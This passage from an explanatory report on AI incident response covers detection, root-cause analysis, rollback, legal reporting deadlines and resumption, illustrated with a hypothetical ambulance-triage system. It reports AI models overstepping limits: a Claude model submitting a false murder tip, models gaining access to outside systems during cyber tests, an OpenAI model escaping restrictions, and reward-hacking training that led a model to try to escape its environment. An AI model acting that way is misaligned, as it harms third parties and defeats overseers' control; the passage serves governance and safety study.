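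Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. Neither the Australian government nor the police in the next case noticed anything until the developer told them, so developers can't rely on outsiders to find such incidents.

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Detection took 72 of the 81 days and notification nine. (PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026) dates the tip to 28 July, which would make the whole delay 71 days.)

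The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic interpreted the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The company called the real-world impact minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable and said their own safeguards had limited the effect. The tip had landed in a spam folder, and police staff check every tip before investigators act on it, so Anthropic had little to do with the low impact.

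A weekly list of every form its models had submitted to outside sites would probably have revealed the tip within days. If these companies had deleted their transcripts after 30 days, they could not have found either incident when they did.

### Finding the cause

An investigation has to consider the environment around a model as well as the model itself. In July, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its cyber security tests and found that Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic dates the earliest incident to April, months before the review found it, and says that it stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began.

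ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026) summarises Anthropic's first analysis. The test instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and in one case a real website had the same name as the invented target. Anthropic also suspected that the models tended to interpret contrary evidence to fit their first assumption and to take potentially harmful actions to reach a goal.

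Anthropic tested a third possible cause, reward hacking, in which a model finds loopholes that earn a high score in training without doing the task. The company trained a model on 80 real training exercises that allowed this. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its test environment and attacked other systems, behaving worse than it had before this training. This is good evidence that such training can cause the behaviour, but not that it caused the incidents in July. Anthropic says misaligned behaviour can have many causes.

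A repair can be too narrow if the investigation stops at the first explanation. After the Philadelphia incident, Anthropic could have just added "submit no forms" to the instructions, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi credits OpenAI for taking a misaligned internal model offline in an earlier case and publishing what went wrong. But he objects that repeatedly repairing individual symptoms does not remove the underlying tendency to find ways round restrictions. A developer can check for this by testing a repair in situations that share the suspected cause but differ in detail. If the ambulance software's developer restored the night ratings, for example, it should also check bank holidays and major accidents, when ambulances are scarce by day.

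### Testing new versions and restoring old ones

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a procedure that prepares for rollback before each upgrade. In a simulation, a robot arm grasps, aligns and places objects, and each skill is a separate module that receives new versions. A new version first enters a register without any control over the arm. Software then checks four things:

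- whether the rest of the system can still call the module in the same way
- whether the existing safety rules cover everything the new version may do
- whether its success rate, timing, retries and rule violations stay close to the old version's
- whether the system could still interrupt the new version and restore the old one

A version that passes goes through isolated tests and then shadow deployment, in which it receives the same inputs as the active version but doesn't control the arm. Only then can it take over. Software keeps monitoring its behaviour and restores the old version if that behaviour drifts too far.

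The fourth check addresses a problem that ordinary safety rules miss. In the paper's example, a new grasping module grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. Every grasp stays within the force limit, but the rollback procedure relies on the alignment check, so the system might not be able to return safely to the old version once the new one takes over.

The researchers created 42 new versions, 24 of them with deliberate faults. The first checks passed all 18 good versions and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. According to the paper, later stages caught the other six. The researchers then compared three approaches over six rounds of upgrades, repeated 15 times. The table gives the averages for the last round.

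| | No upgrades | Every upgrade installed at once | Upgrades checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Rule violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The safety benefit is clear, but the paper's claim that checked upgrades keep most of the performance gain is doubtful. On these averages, checking kept 1.9 of the 7.4 points gained, about a quarter, though results varied so much between runs that the true share is uncertain. The loss may be partly because the system rejects good versions. In a further experiment with looser and stricter safety settings, it stopped every faulty version but also seems to have rejected between 54% and 64% of the good ones. The paper labels these figures false acceptances, but its explanation fits only false rejections.

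To test rollback, the researchers activated new versions and then disturbed the arm with sensor noise, delays and unfamiliar conditions. Restoring the old version returned the system to a safe working state in 79.6% of 240 attempts. The rest failed even though the old version was always available in the simulation. Without the fourth check, the success rate would have been 58.3%, a figure calculated from recorded data rather than a new experiment.

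The faults were built to match the four kinds of problem that the checks look for. Emergent behaviour is by definition unplanned, so the checks would probably miss more in a real system than they did in the test.

### What rollback cannot restore

Restoring the ambulance software's earlier version would not help people who had already waited too long. If the software took 100 calls a night and rated nine of those too low, then after three weeks the service would have 189 calls to review and some callers to contact. Other actions can't be undone either. OpenAI couldn't reverse the reading of the Medicare files, and the false tip was still in the police's spam folder when Anthropic reported the incident. Some systems allow a compensating action, such as reclaiming a wrong refund, but someone has to identify the errors first, and the restored version has no record of them.

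The sooner a developer notices a problem, the less learning a rollback discards. ITmedia reports that in February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview and went back three days. It lost only a few days of training because it noticed the problem within days. If the ambulance software had learned to recognise heatstroke during a heatwave in the same three weeks, its developer would have to choose between keeping that ability and restoring safe night ratings.

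The developer could instead restore the old version and retrain it on the three weeks of corrections, leaving out any that operators made because no ambulance was free. This is possible only if the log shows why operators changed each rating.

The developer also has to decide how far to roll back. Suppose the software updates every night and the company has kept 90 versions. The developer can run the same stored night calls through the middle version, then through the middle of whichever half contains the change, and repeat until it finds the version where the problem began. Seven rounds are enough, because 2⁷ is 128. This works if the problem, once it appears, stays in every later version. If the ratings fell gradually, no single update caused the drop, and the developer has to choose the last version that was still good enough.

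Rolling back a system may not correct errors it has already caused in other systems that use its output. Suppose the ambulance service plans its night shifts with other software that counts calls rated 1. After three weeks in which too few calls were rated 1, that software has scheduled fewer crews. Once the old version returns, calls rated 1 rise from 11 to 20 in 100, but the next fortnight's rota still has too few ambulances. The service would have to correct the rota, and any records that used the low ratings, before or together with the rollback. A company can prepare by listing which systems read the software's output.

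### Reporting deadlines

The legal deadline for reporting may arrive before anyone has found the cause, so a first report often has to be incomplete. Article 73 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows this.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developer of a high-risk system, to the national authority | 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | EU law; like the monitoring duty, probably no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
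| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | Developers that sign the Code, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary commitment |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California law in force |
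| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | New York law, applies from 1 January 2027 |

Reporting periods generally start when the company becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, which would meet a 15-day limit even though 81 days had passed since the event. A company that rarely reads its logs therefore has fewer deadlines to meet. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by requiring large developers to review their agents' outside actions at fixed intervals. Under Article 73, the 15 days can also start when the deployer becomes aware, so an ambulance service that waited a week to tell the software company would use up almost half of the company's reporting time.

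Reporting duties are also limited by what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to evade control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare case and the false tip do not seem to qualify. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach comes closer to covering the Medicare case, but OpenAI could argue that access to aggregate statistics was not serious. Both disclosures therefore depended largely on the companies' own choices.

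### Deciding when to resume

In September, OpenAI paused training, evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools. It said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished further adversarial tests, in which people or models try to defeat the safeguards. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped its restrictions, and TechSpot reports that the company planned a fresh run with additional work on alignment.

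OpenAI set these conditions and judged for itself whether it had met them. It also had a commercial reason to be quick, since a pause delays its next products. Eleven days may have been enough to close the network gap, but it is a short time to establish why a model looked for one. Restarting with the internet cut off makes more sense if OpenAI hadn't fully answered that question, because the restriction doesn't depend on the model's motives.

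After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI resumed work in stages. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, then kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. OpenAI has since had teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. These attempts test the containment, but they can't show that a future model won't find another way out.

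The ambulance service can resume in stages too. It could set its conditions for resuming before any incident, and give the decision to the medical director, who doesn't have to meet the software company's sales targets. The repaired software could rate night calls for two weeks while operators set priorities without seeing its ratings. The service would then compare the software's ratings with the operators' decisions, starting with the calls the software had given a lower priority. If the software passed, the service would keep comparing its day and night ratings each month in case the known fault returned.
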